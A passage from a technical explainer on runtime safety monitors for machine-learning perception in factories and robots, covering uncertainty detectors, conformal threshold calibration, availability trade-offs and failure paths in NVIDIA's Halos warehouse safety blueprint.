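Some later detectors replace the hard edges of a box with a graded score. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (2025), use a detector that compares a new input's activations with those from past correct and incorrect predictions. When it flags a prediction, their system also retrieves earlier mistakes with similar activations, which could help a worker understand why a machine has stopped. They set the flagging threshold by maximising the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy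 that is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. On 1,000 digits, the detector scored 0.48. This measure gives no extra weight to missed hazards, so it is poorly suited to the welding press.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to find unknown inputs is to train several models and compare their outputs. The models may have different structures or be trained on different samples of the data. They usually agree on familiar inputs because they were all fitted to similar examples. Training constrains their outputs much less on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement suggests that the input is unknown.

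The average answer hides this information. Suppose two models give a 98% probability that the cell is clear and two give 2%. The average is 50%, the same as if all four had said 50%. The spread of the answers tells the two cases apart. If p is each model's probability and m is the average, then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 in both cases. The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the individual models' predictions, and the second is the disagreement between them. When two models give 98% and two give 2%, the terms are about 0.02 and 0.23, so nearly all of the uncertainty is disagreement. When all four give 50%, the terms are 0.25 and 0.

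*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lack of knowledge, which can be reduced, from randomness like that of a coin toss, which cannot. It notes that uncertainty measures typically combine the two. Under default-deny, the press stays stopped in either case, but the distinction matters when someone tries to reduce the number of stops. More training pictures should help if the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, but not if it comes from an ambiguous picture, as with the hose and the boot.

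Ensembles need more computation than a single model, because every model has to process every input. They also miss unknown inputs on which all the models make the same mistake. Zoppi and colleagues measured how often this happens with pairs of classifiers. On three datasets of machine and network records, a decision tree gave wrong answers 10.4% of the time, and a logistic regression that withheld its less confident answers did so 8.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.9% of inputs, but both were wrong on 6%. On photographs, two networks that withheld low-confidence answers were wrong 5.1% and 6.5% of the time, and both were wrong on about 4% of the images. The second network was therefore also wrong on most of the images the first got wrong. Models that learn from the same pictures of a welding cell could easily all make the same mistake about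 drills.

### Classifiers that can withhold an answer

Zoppi and colleagues call a classifier fail-controlled if it is combined with other components so that it can withhold its answer as well as answer correctly or wrongly. They describe nine ways to build one and tested seven. The last column of the table gives the share of unknown inputs on which each design withheld its answer, first for network attacks, then for software errors, then for faults in a metro system. The researchers made inputs unknown by leaving some kinds of attack, error or fault out of the training data.

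| Design | When it withholds the answer | Work at run time | Unknown inputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | Its built-in confidence measure is low | Depends on the classifier | Not tested |
| Watchdog timer | It takes unusually long or short to answer | Almost none extra | Not tested |
| Input check | A separate model finds the input abnormal | One extra model | 83%, 82%, 100% |
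| Output check | The highest probability is below 80% | Almost none extra | 0%, 4%, 0% |
| Safety wrapper | The input check or the output check fails | One extra model | 78%, 50%, 98% |
| Recovery blocks | Every model in a sequence withholds its answer | Up to all models, one after another | 73%, 48%, 98% |
| Voting | Too few models agree | All models | 83%, 82%, 100% |
| Weighted voting | As above, but some models count for more | All models | 78%, 49%, 98% |
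| Stacking | A further model decides from all the answers | All models, then one more | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The output check did badly because its main classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), was almost always more than 80% confident, even on attacks it had never seen. But a logistic regression with the same 80% threshold withheld 62% of all its answers about network attacks. The safety wrapper scored lower than the input check only because it used a different model to check inputs.

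The researchers also tested a second version of the recovery blocks, which ended with a decision tree that always gives an answer. This version gave an answer for every unknown input. Although the earlier components often abstained, adding the tree made the whole system default-allow.

Stacking also never withheld an answer. Its final model learned that an input is probably an anomaly when the other components withhold their answers, so it labelled such inputs as anomalies instead of abstaining. In effect, it learned to treat unknown as invalid, which made it almost perfectly accurate on the metro data. It could learn this because every unknown input in these datasets was an attack, an error or a fault. In a factory where most unfamiliar objects are harmless, a model trained the same way might learn to let unfamiliar objects through.

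Withholding answers prevents errors but can also discard correct answers. On 1,000 network records, the random forest alone gives 123 wrong answers. With a safety wrapper, it gives 25 wrong answers and withholds 223, of which 98 would have been wrong and 125 right. The wrapper removes about 80% of the errors, but more than half of the answers it withholds are correct. On the metro data, an input check removed 99.8% of the errors, and almost every answer it withheld would have been wrong. These errors include normal records labelled as anomalies, which would be false alarms in a safety check, so the figures are not a direct count of missed hazards.

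The image results are harder to interpret. Zoppi and colleagues report that an input check withheld its answer on 83% to 99% of the unknown images, which made up 20% of the test sets. At those rates, it would have withheld at least 16% of all answers, but they report an average of 3.2%.

### The SPROUT wrapper

SPROUT, which Khokhar and colleagues published in 2026, combines several signs of error and learns how much weight to give each one. It needs the main classifier's probabilities but not its internals, so a factory could use it even if the supplier of its check won't disclose how the check works.

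SPROUT can calculate nine measures of uncertainty. Two check the input itself, one by testing whether its values lie within their usual ranges and the other by measuring how well an autoencoder can reproduce it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, and it tends to do this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Two measures use the main classifier's probabilities. Four use other models, mostly to check whether they agree with the main classifier. The last checks whether the classifier gives similar training examples the same label.

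Another model, the adjudicator, uses these numbers to determine whether the answer should be trusted. For tabular data, it is a random forest trained on more than 13 million predictions by nine kinds of classifier on 26 datasets. It can monitor a new classifier on a new dataset, but calculating most of the measures still requires training data from the new task.

Khokhar and colleagues used 31 tabular and 4 image datasets, covering network intrusions, fake biometric signals, hardware failures and connected devices as well as ordinary photographs. The results varied a lot:

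- A logistic regression that got 22.63% of its answers wrong on one intrusion dataset gave no wrong answers with SPROUT, which withheld 22.64% of all answers. This is close to the ideal of withholding every error and nothing else.
- On food photographs, the wrong answers of an image network called AlexNet fell from 16.69% to 3.28%.
- On small photographs of animals and vehicles, SPROUT caught nearly all the errors, but on flowers and facial expressions it caught only a small share.
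- For classifiers that learn without labels, it at least halved the errors but still missed many of them on one dataset of industrial pressure readings.

On another intrusion dataset, SPROUT withheld about as many answers as the classifier got wrong, but it often withheld correct answers and let many wrong ones through. A refusal rate that matches the error rate is therefore no evidence that a check is working.

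SPROUT made classification four to five times slower. This hardly matters for the welding press. But if a car's check takes 50 ms, SPROUT would add 150 to 200 ms, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 5 to 7 m. In the earlier example of an unidentified object 100 m ahead, the car had only 21 m before it had to start braking. Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the faster measures when time is short, though this catches fewer errors.

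The most useful measures, comparisons with other models, were also among the slowest. By a standard importance score, they accounted for 88% of the adjudicator's decisions on labelled tables and 59% on images. The autoencoder, the measure most directly aimed at novel inputs, accounted for 2% and 9%.

That low weight may reflect how the researchers trained the adjudicator. Each classifier learned from part of a dataset and made predictions on the rest, so most of its errors were probably on familiar kinds of input. An adjudicator that rarely sees novel inputs in training is unlikely to learn to rely on a novelty measure. SPROUT's results therefore don't show how often it would catch a drill on the floor of a welding cell.

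The adjudicator is itself a two-class classifier with no "unknown" verdict for unfamiliar combinations of measures, so SPROUT is not default-deny by construction. An engineer could add a rule that refuses any output with such a combination. It would also make sense to leave some kinds of object out of the main classifier's training data, as Zoppi and colleagues did with attacks, and use them to train the adjudicator. The engineer would then need to keep other kinds back for testing, to find out whether the adjudicator had learned to recognise novelty or only the kinds it was trained on.

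## Setting the threshold and counting the false alarms

Most of the detectors described so far can score how unfamiliar or doubtful an output is. The check returns "unknown" when the score is above a threshold, so a lower threshold makes the check stricter. A factory that buys a finished check may be able to adjust only the threshold.

### Coverage and accepted-output error

As the threshold tightens, the check returns "unknown" more often and its coverage falls. Accepted-output error, the share of accepted outputs that are invalid, usually falls too. Research on classifiers that can decline to answer uses a similar pair of measures, which Guerin and colleagues call coverage and selective risk.

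The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 requests to start the welding cell, 10 of them made while something is inside. In every row, the check returns "invalid" for the same 5 valid and 3 invalid outputs, and the cell follows default-deny.

| Threshold | Valid outputs judged "unknown" | Invalid outputs judged "unknown" | Coverage | False alarms | Missed hazards | Accepted-output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
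| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5 | 7 | 0.71% |
| Loose | 10 | 4 | 98.6% | 15 | 3 | 0.31% |
| Medium (the earlier example) | 30 | 6 | 96.4% | 35 | 1 | 0.10% |
| Strict | 200 | 6 | 79.4% | 205 | 1 | 0.13% |
| Very strict | 600 | 7 | 39.3% | 605 | 0 | 0% |

Going from no threshold to a loose one catches 4 more hazards and adds 10 false alarms, while going from medium to strict adds 170 false alarms and catches no more hazards. The error rate among accepted outputs rises slightly at the strict setting, because the one missed hazard is now among 786 accepted outputs instead of 956. The check rates that hazard as familiar, so only a threshold that refuses most valid outputs will catch it. At that threshold, the cell refuses six starts in ten, too many for the earlier estimate of €50 per stop to hold.

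### Conformal calibration

An engineer without examples of hazards can still set a threshold by deciding how many false alarms to allow. Conformal prediction, which can also tell novel inputs from ambiguous ones, provides a rule for calculating that threshold. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, apply it to a detector that monitors a surgical robot during tasks such as picking up a needle. The detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes in response to the robot's commands. Its score measures how far the actual view differs from the view predicted by that normal pattern.

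With 199 calibration runs and a 5% allowance for false alarms, the method works like this:

1. Record 199 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Compute the score throughout each run and keep only the highest value.
3. Sort the 199 peak scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 199 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 190. (Round up if the result is not a whole number.)
5. Use the 190th smallest peak score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

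If a new successful run is of the same kind as the other 199, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if its score ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes another failure detector for robots, leaves out this correction and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. The omission matters most with few runs. With 20 runs, the uncorrected rule picks the 19th smallest score, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 200 runs, the chance is 5.5%.

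A 5% allowance requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest peak score among them. A 0.1% allowance requires at least 999 runs. The 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have recorded, so the true false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher or lower. The rate is above 10% for about one in seven sets of 19 runs, but for fewer than one in a hundred sets of 199 runs.

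Huang and colleagues tested their detector on four tasks with twenty kinds of failure. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs. When they trained it four times from different random starting points, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%. They calibrated each camera separately, so two cameras that are each allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs could together raise them in up to 10%.

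### No bound on missed hazards

Conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate for runs like the calibration runs. It doesn't bound the rate of missed hazards, because none of the five steps uses examples of hazards. If an engineer replaced the detector's score with a random number, the five steps would still limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, but the check would catch only about 5% of hazards.

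The 95.6% detection rate is therefore a measurement on the failures in the test. Of these, 90 arose naturally and the researchers induced 230, for example by restraining the tissue or freezing the camera image. The detector could do much better or much worse on a new kind of failure. If a drill in the welding cell scores about the same as an empty floor, any threshold that lets the cell run when the floor is empty will also let it run when the drill is there.

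The bound on false alarms also no longer holds when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as possible causes, and recommends recalibrating during long deployments. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a detector on familiar tasks before using it on new ones, and notes that the guarantee then holds only approximately. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which also sets thresholds by conformal prediction, one of the detectors flagged about 60% of the successful runs on real robots. The new runs may have differed from the calibration runs, or there may have been too few runs in either set.

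One risk of recalibrating is that a drill left unnoticed in the cell during a calibration run can produce a high score that raises the threshold. With only 19 runs and a 5% allowance, that one score could set the threshold by itself.

### Why runs count and frames do not

The argument about ranks requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If each of the 199 runs contains 1,000 camera frames, the engineer has 199,000 scores but can't calibrate on all of them, because frames from the same run are not exchangeable with frames from a new one. They share lighting, objects and gripper wear, and each frame looks much like the one before it. Ward and colleagues explain that whole runs can still be exchangeable, so the solution is to reduce each run to a single number.

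Calibrating on frames would also limit only the share of frames flagged. If the check may flag 5% of frames, 1,000-frame runs could average 50 flagged frames each, and nearly every run could include an alarm. Calibrating on each run's peak score instead limits the chance of any alarm during a run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this form of guarantee.

Using the peak lets the most difficult moment of a run determine the threshold for the whole run. For example, if the score always jumps when the gripper touches an object, the threshold has to be above that jump, so a smaller but abnormal rise during a quiet phase goes unnoticed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the peak simple but conservative and instead describes a threshold that varies during the run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also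 use varying thresholds.

Ward and colleagues keep a constant threshold but smooth the score over 50 readings before taking the peak, which removes brief spikes. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) ignore a fixed fraction of the highest readings in each run. They found that raising or lowering the calibrated threshold made their safety filter less accurate.

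The engineer also has to decide what counts as a run. In the welding cell, a whole shift is a safer unit than a single start, because starts on the same morning share the same light and batch of parts. At three shifts a day, recording 199 shifts takes more than two months, and by then the daylight in the factory may have changed with the season.

### Thirty checks a second

A press needs a check only when it starts, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one needless refusal in 1,000 starts. A robot arm that works near people may need a check on every camera frame. At 30 checks a second, an eight-hour shift has 864,000 checks, and the same rate gives 864 needless refusals, or about one every 33 seconds. Workers are unlikely to tolerate a robot that stops that often.

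One remedy is to stop the robot only after three refusals in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. With 864,000 checks per shift, the robot would stop needlessly about once in 1,160 shifts. Waiting for two more frames adds 0.07 seconds, during which a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.11 metres.

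But the errors are not independent, since a reflection that causes a false refusal in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose that each false refusal has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 864 refusals then fall into about 86 bursts, and 81% of these last for at least three frames. So the robot makes about 70 needless stops per shift, instead of the one every 1,160 shifts expected if the errors were independent.

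The rule also delays justified stops. If the check flags a person's hand in only half of the frames, scattered at random, it needs 14 frames on average to produce three refusals in a row. That takes 0.47 seconds, in which the person walks 0.75 metres. A hazard that the check flags in only two consecutive frames never stops the robot. Until the third refusal, the robot keeps acting on outputs that the check has refused, so the design is default-allow for those frames.

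An engineer can avoid assuming independence by calibrating the whole rule on recorded shifts. For each shift, the engineer keeps the highest level that the score stayed at or above for three consecutive frames. Applying the five steps of conformal calibration to 199 of these numbers, with a 5% allowance, limits needless stops to about one shift in 20 if new shifts resemble the recorded ones.

### Tuning a threshold for unforeseen threats

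If some examples of errors are available, an engineer can look for the threshold that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works when the errors that occur in use differ in kind from the examples.

The researchers built 24 monitors, using three collections of small images, two networks for each collection and four detectors for each network. Each detector had to reject the network's wrong answers and accept its right ones, whether or not the image was familiar. The researchers tested the monitors against nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three distortions (brightening, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of deliberate attack. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different datasets and tested it on a mixture of familiar images and images showing that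 threat.

| Tuning data | What it assumes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | Nothing is known about the threat | Best choice if the threat is unknown |
| Familiar images and the coming threat | The threat is known | Best overall |
| Familiar images and the eight other threats | Generic threats can stand in for the unknown one | No overall benefit over familiar images alone |
| Familiar images and all nine threats | The threat is known, along with many others | Statistically no different from leaving the coming threat out |

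Familiar images alone can be enough to set a threshold because the networks get some of them wrong. Adding generic threats makes the scores harder to separate, because some distorted images get high scores even though the network reads them correctly, and subtle attacks cause errors with low scores. The other threats also reduce the influence of the one that matters, which explains why including it among eight others made no difference.

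The threshold also depends on which measure the tuning maximises. Dang and colleagues began with F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of errors that the check refused). In 13% of the experiments, the resulting threshold refused every test image. This can happen when most answers in the tuning data are wrong. If 80% are wrong, refusing every answer gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

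They then tried balancing the data before using F1 and, separately, using the g-mean, which is the square root of recall times specificity. Specificity is the share of correct answers that the check accepts. A check that refuses everything has a specificity of 0, and so a g-mean of 0. Balanced F1 caught more errors, and the g-mean caused fewer false alarms. For an unknown threat, the researchers recommend familiar images and the g-mean.

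They also tested a common rule that sets the threshold so the check accepts 95% of correct answers, which resembles conformal calibration with a 5% allowance. This rule caught fewer errors than the g-mean.

The g-mean would still be a poor choice for the welding press, because it gives missed hazards and false alarms equal weight. A check that catches 90% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs has a g-mean of 0.9. A check that catches 81% of errors and accepts every correct output has the same g-mean but misses nearly twice as many hazards.

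The study ranks the tuning methods, so it does not show how much safety a factory would lose by not knowing the threat. It does cast doubt on many published results, because researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but an engineer who has never seen the threat may not find it.

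Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, and these raise the same problem. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranking of detectors can change with the set of unfamiliar images used to tune them. The paper proposes using part of the training data as the unfamiliar images. Its method hides some of the classes, trains a copy of the network on the rest and tunes the detector to flag the hidden classes as unfamiliar. It repeats this with different hidden classes, then applies the settings that work best on average to the original network.

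The benefit was largest for detectors with several settings. One detector with seven settings monitored a network trained on 100 classes of photographs. Tuning it on hidden classes instead of random noise raised its AUROC for recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 79%. For detectors with a single setting, the differences were mostly smaller and less consistent. The method takes a lot of computation because it trains the network many times. It also chooses the settings by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the engineer still has to set one.

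### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for comparing a machine that has a check with the same machine without one. In their simplest form, each is a share of all outputs:

- Safety gain is the share that are invalid and that the check refuses.
- Residual hazard is the share that are invalid and that the check accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that are valid and that the check refuses.

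Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the machine's hazard without the check. In the example of 1,000 requests to start the cell, default-deny with the medium threshold has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.035. For default-allow, the figures are 0.003, 0.007 and 0.005.

The full definitions also account for consequences by comparing how safely the machine would operate, and how much work it would do, with and without the check. A harmless error therefore adds nothing to the hazard, and the safety gain can be negative if needless emergency stops cause more accidents than the check prevents.

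Dario and colleagues used the simple form for their runway detector. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Accepted-output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| Model's internal states | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89% | 18.1% |
| Internal states and operating conditions | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72% | 17.6% |
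| Both of these and resemblance to training data | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together cut the residual hazard roughly in half, but mostly by rejecting more images. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut it to 0.120. The images that the monitors accepted were only slightly more reliable than the full set, and adding the third monitor did not make them more reliable. When the researchers blurred the images moderately, the monitor for resemblance to training data cut the residual hazard to zero by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

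Availability was also a main concern of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025). Its monitor uses the weather, scene, time of day and image quality to predict whether a car's object detector is likely to miss something. It uses fuzzy rules, which can partly apply to a situation, so that people can read the reasons for a refusal. The monitor learned ten groups of conditions from about 6,100 driving images and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One of the two was a dark city street on a clear night. The researchers excluded both groups from the car's operating domain and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of the validation images, about 2,300 images.

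Most missed objects are harmless, so the researchers also counted hazardous misses, in which the detector misses a car in the area directly ahead. The table gives these results, and the last two columns again follow from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images refused | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusal | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 43% | 40% |
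| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 39% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 40% | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 77% | 85% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 3% | 0% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without much loss of availability. The table supports the claim about availability, but the monitor did not catch a single hazardous miss. They attribute its low safety gain to the restricted operating domain, which left little hazard to remove. But about 11 hazardous images remained, and a monitor that refused 3% of images at random would probably have caught none of them either. The test is too small to show whether the fuzzy monitor does better than chance on hazardous misses. The monitor did somewhat better on missed objects of every kind, since about 55% of the images it refused contained one, compared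 with 41% of all test images.

The comparison between monitors is also rough. If all the monitors were tested on the same images, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

The neural network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses, but it refused 77% of the images, and refusing that many at random would have caught about 77% of the hazardous misses. Its availability cost is 160 times its safety gain. By the cost rule, it is worth using only if acting on an invalid output is more than 160 times as harmful as a needless refusal. That ratio was 100 for the car on the motorway in the earlier example, so the monitor would not be worth using there.

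## Turning a refusal into a safe action

A refusal helps only if it makes the machine do something safe. It may pass through several programs and a network before it reaches the motors, and a mistake at any point can leave the machine running. The chip company NVIDIA publishes a design detailed enough to trace a refusal from the check to the motors.

In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software. It includes the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, in which cameras fixed to a building monitor forklifts and robots. The cameras can see past a wall or a load that blocks a machine's own sensors. The blueprint's main example is a forklift loading a trailer at a warehouse dock. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* says the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. The newest numbered version, 1.3, is an early-access release, and NVIDIA's *Release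 Notes* warn against using some of its features in production. The documentation explains how the design should behave, which is weaker evidence than a record from a working warehouse.

The design has five main parts:

1. A perception system finds people and machines in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering the trailer.
2. A camera monitor judges whether the picture from each camera is fit to use.
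3. An integrator combines events from different cameras and adds the monitor's verdicts.
4. A decision maker turns the events into commands.
5. A receiver at the machine carries out the commands.

A gateway program relays messages from the integrator to the decision maker. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)*, each company that installs the system writes its own decision logic, and NVIDIA supplies two reference versions, one for the forklift and one for a robot working near people.

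### Refusing at start-up

The camera monitor is a learned safety check. During installation, it records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour over a set time, five minutes in NVIDIA's example. In operation, it compares new pictures with that record. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* lists the faults the monitor can detect, including a blocked or fogged lens, lost focus, corrupted video and a lost connection.

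When the system starts, the monitor reports each camera as invalid until it has processed a sustained streak of healthy frames from that camera. An earlier description by NVIDIA mentions only the first frames, so the current wording is stricter. If the monitor instead assumed that cameras were healthy until it found a fault, the system could act on images from a blocked camera just after start-up.

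The monitor checks a picture's quality, not its content. A drill on the floor of the welding cell would hardly change the overall brightness or sharpness, so a monitor of this kind would probably pass the picture. It would probably also pass a frozen picture of a normal scene. It deals mainly with bad data, and the perception system still has to recognise people and forklifts correctly.

A missing monitor also leaves a gap. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* tells users to run the system without the monitor if the processor it needs is unavailable. The monitor is default-deny while it starts up, but without it the decision maker presumably accepts events from every camera, because nothing reports any of them as invalid.

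### The forklift rule

The system can mute, or temporarily switch off, the forklift's own safety function. This function presumably slows or stops the forklift near obstacles, so the walls of a trailer would keep triggering it. While the function is muted, people nearby depend on the fixed cameras.

According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision maker mutes the safety function only if the forklift is in the trailer, nobody is inside the trailer and nobody is in a restricted area around its gate. If any of these conditions fails, the decision maker turns the function back on. The table shows how this rule applies during one visit by a worker.

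| Event | Forklift in trailer | People counted in trailer | Restricted area | Safety function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System starts | No | 0 | Clear | On |
| Forklift enters the trailer | Yes | 0 | Clear | Muted |
| Worker steps into the restricted area | Yes | 0 | Occupied | On |
| Worker walks into the trailer | Yes | 1 | Occupied | On |
| Restricted area clears | Yes | 1 | Clear | On |
| Worker comes back out | Yes | 0 | Occupied | On |
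| Worker walks away | Yes | 0 | Clear | Muted |

The rule is default-deny in form, because muting requires three positive conditions. But the decision maker relies on a running count of people in the trailer rather than checking inside each time it applies the rule. It adds one when a person crosses a virtual line at the gate to enter and subtracts one when a person comes out. If the perception system misses the worker's crossing in the fourth row, the count stays at 0, and the decision maker mutes the safety function once the restricted area clears, with the worker still inside.

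The reference version also handles only one forklift. NVIDIA warns that with two forklifts in the same area, the system may not reliably match a command to the right one.

### Silence and stale data

Unlike the current in a closed safety circuit, the forklift's permission continues when the signals stop. The decision maker updates the three conditions only when an event arrives. Suppose the perception system crashes while the forklift is working in the trailer with its safety function muted. If a worker then walks in, nothing reports the crossing, and the function stays muted until some other mechanism detects the crash.

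The main mechanism is a heartbeat, a short message that one program sends to another at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The table shows how long the receiver, at its default or shipped settings, waits for a heartbeat before it declares a fault. The last column gives the distance a person walks in that time at 1.6 metres a second.

| Heartbeat | Missed heartbeats allowed | Time to detect silence | Distance walked |
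|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway to decision maker | 10 | About 20 seconds | 32 m |
| Decision maker to receiver | 10 | About 55 seconds | 87 m |
| Other programs to integrator | 50 | About 250 seconds | 400 m |

These heartbeats can show that a program has died, but they are much too slow to protect someone who is already walking towards the machine. NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* suggests allowing 3 to 5 missed heartbeats where the integrator needs to detect faults quickly, but detection still takes 15 to 25 seconds. The example commands in NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* allow the receiver 100 misses, or about nine minutes. The guide says to use that setting only for demonstrations, but an engineer could carry it into a real installation by copying the command.

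A heartbeat also shows only that a program is running. The program that reads messages from the perception system drops malformed ones without reporting an error. It logs other errors in receiving messages but does not raise a software failure for them. NVIDIA notes that these problems show up as an absence of events. But elsewhere the same guide lists a persistent loss of this connection as a cause of software failure, so an installer would have to test which description is right.

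Late messages need a different remedy. The integrator compares each event's time stamp with the clock and marks the event as stale if it is more than a second old. But a person who was 2.5 m from the robot in a reading just under a second old could now be 0.9 m away, and the reading would still count as fresh.

Shortening the limit creates another problem. If someone sets it to zero or less by mistake, the software substitutes 5 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 33 milliseconds between frames, so nearly every event would probably be stale by the time it reached the integrator. In the robot example, the decision maker skips stale events, so it would skip nearly every warning, even though the system might look very strict.

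### The latch and its release

Some faults put the decision maker into a latched safe state. It turns the forklift's safety function on, reports an error and keeps repeating both commands. The faults are:

- missing heartbeats from the gateway
- a fault in the integrator
- no fresh decision data within a time limit
- an error in the numbering of messages from the gateway, such as a gap where a message was lost
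- invalid verdicts for all safety-relevant cameras

The latch stays on even after the fault disappears. This makes sense for the forklift because its permission depends on past events. While the gateway is down, a worker may walk into the trailer without being counted. The count would then be wrong even after the gateway recovers and every program is working normally, so someone needs to look inside the trailer before the forklift can safely continue.

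NVIDIA added the latch in version 1.3, along with a release procedure:

1. The decision maker reports the error to the receiver, which asks whether it is safe to return to normal.
2. An operator types "release", and the receiver sends a release request.
3. If any fault is still active, the decision maker denies the request and repeats the safe commands.
4. If every fault has cleared, the decision maker acknowledges the request and again commands the safety function to stay on.
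5. Only then does it clear the latch and reset its record of events.

Under step 4, a release does not itself mute anything, since the forklift still has to meet the three conditions. Step 5 follows step 4 so that the latch stays on until the decision maker has sent both replies. Otherwise, the decision maker could lose a fault that occurs during the exchange.

The decision maker can check for software faults but cannot check whether the area is clear, so NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that the forklift and all workers are out of the trailer and the area around it before they release the latch. This step is more important because the reset probably sets the count of people to zero. A worker still inside would then not be counted, and the next forklift to enter could have its safety function muted.

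Two kinds of restart can bypass the operator. When the receiver restarts, it sends a release request as soon as it receives a message from the decision maker. If the fault has cleared by then, the latch is released without anyone having looked in the trailer. The decision maker keeps the latch only in its working memory, so restarting the decision maker also clears the latch. NVIDIA says not to restart the decision maker as a way to recover, but someone trying to get a stopped forklift moving may well restart everything first.

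### How a refusal can get lost

NVIDIA's second example concerns a robot that works near people. If the nearest person is more than 2 m away, the robot works normally. Between 1 m and 2 m it slows down, and below 1 m it makes an emergency stop. NVIDIA labels the example a preview, and the receiver in it is a program that simulates the robot's controller.

The decision maker gets several readings at once and turns them into one command. It first skips any reading that is stale or comes from a source marked as unhealthy or untrusted. If no usable reading is left, it sends no command. The receiver follows the most cautious command from each 100-millisecond window. If a window contains no commands, the receiver keeps the robot doing what it was already doing.

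Together, these choices can turn a refusal into permission, although each seems reasonable alone. An engineer wouldn't want a robot to act on bad data, or to jerk to a halt because of one late message. In the table, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. After 0.4 seconds, the system marks the perception readings as untrusted, although the distances are correct.

| Time | Actual distance | Reading | Command sent | Robot |
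|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | Safe, trusted | Normal | Normal speed |
| 0.5 s | 2.2 m | Safe, untrusted | None | Normal speed |
| 1.0 s | 1.4 m | Warning, untrusted | None | Normal speed |
| 1.5 s | 0.6 m | Critical, untrusted | None | Normal speed |

This trace is inferred from the documented rules and is not a recorded failure. If it is right, the person reaches the robot after about 1.9 seconds, and until then only a timeout or the robot's own sensors could stop the robot. The timeouts may not help, because the gateway is still running and sending heartbeats, and the cameras may all be healthy. The time limit on fresh decision data might apply, but the integrator sends a routine status message only every 5 seconds, so the limit is presumably longer than 5 seconds.

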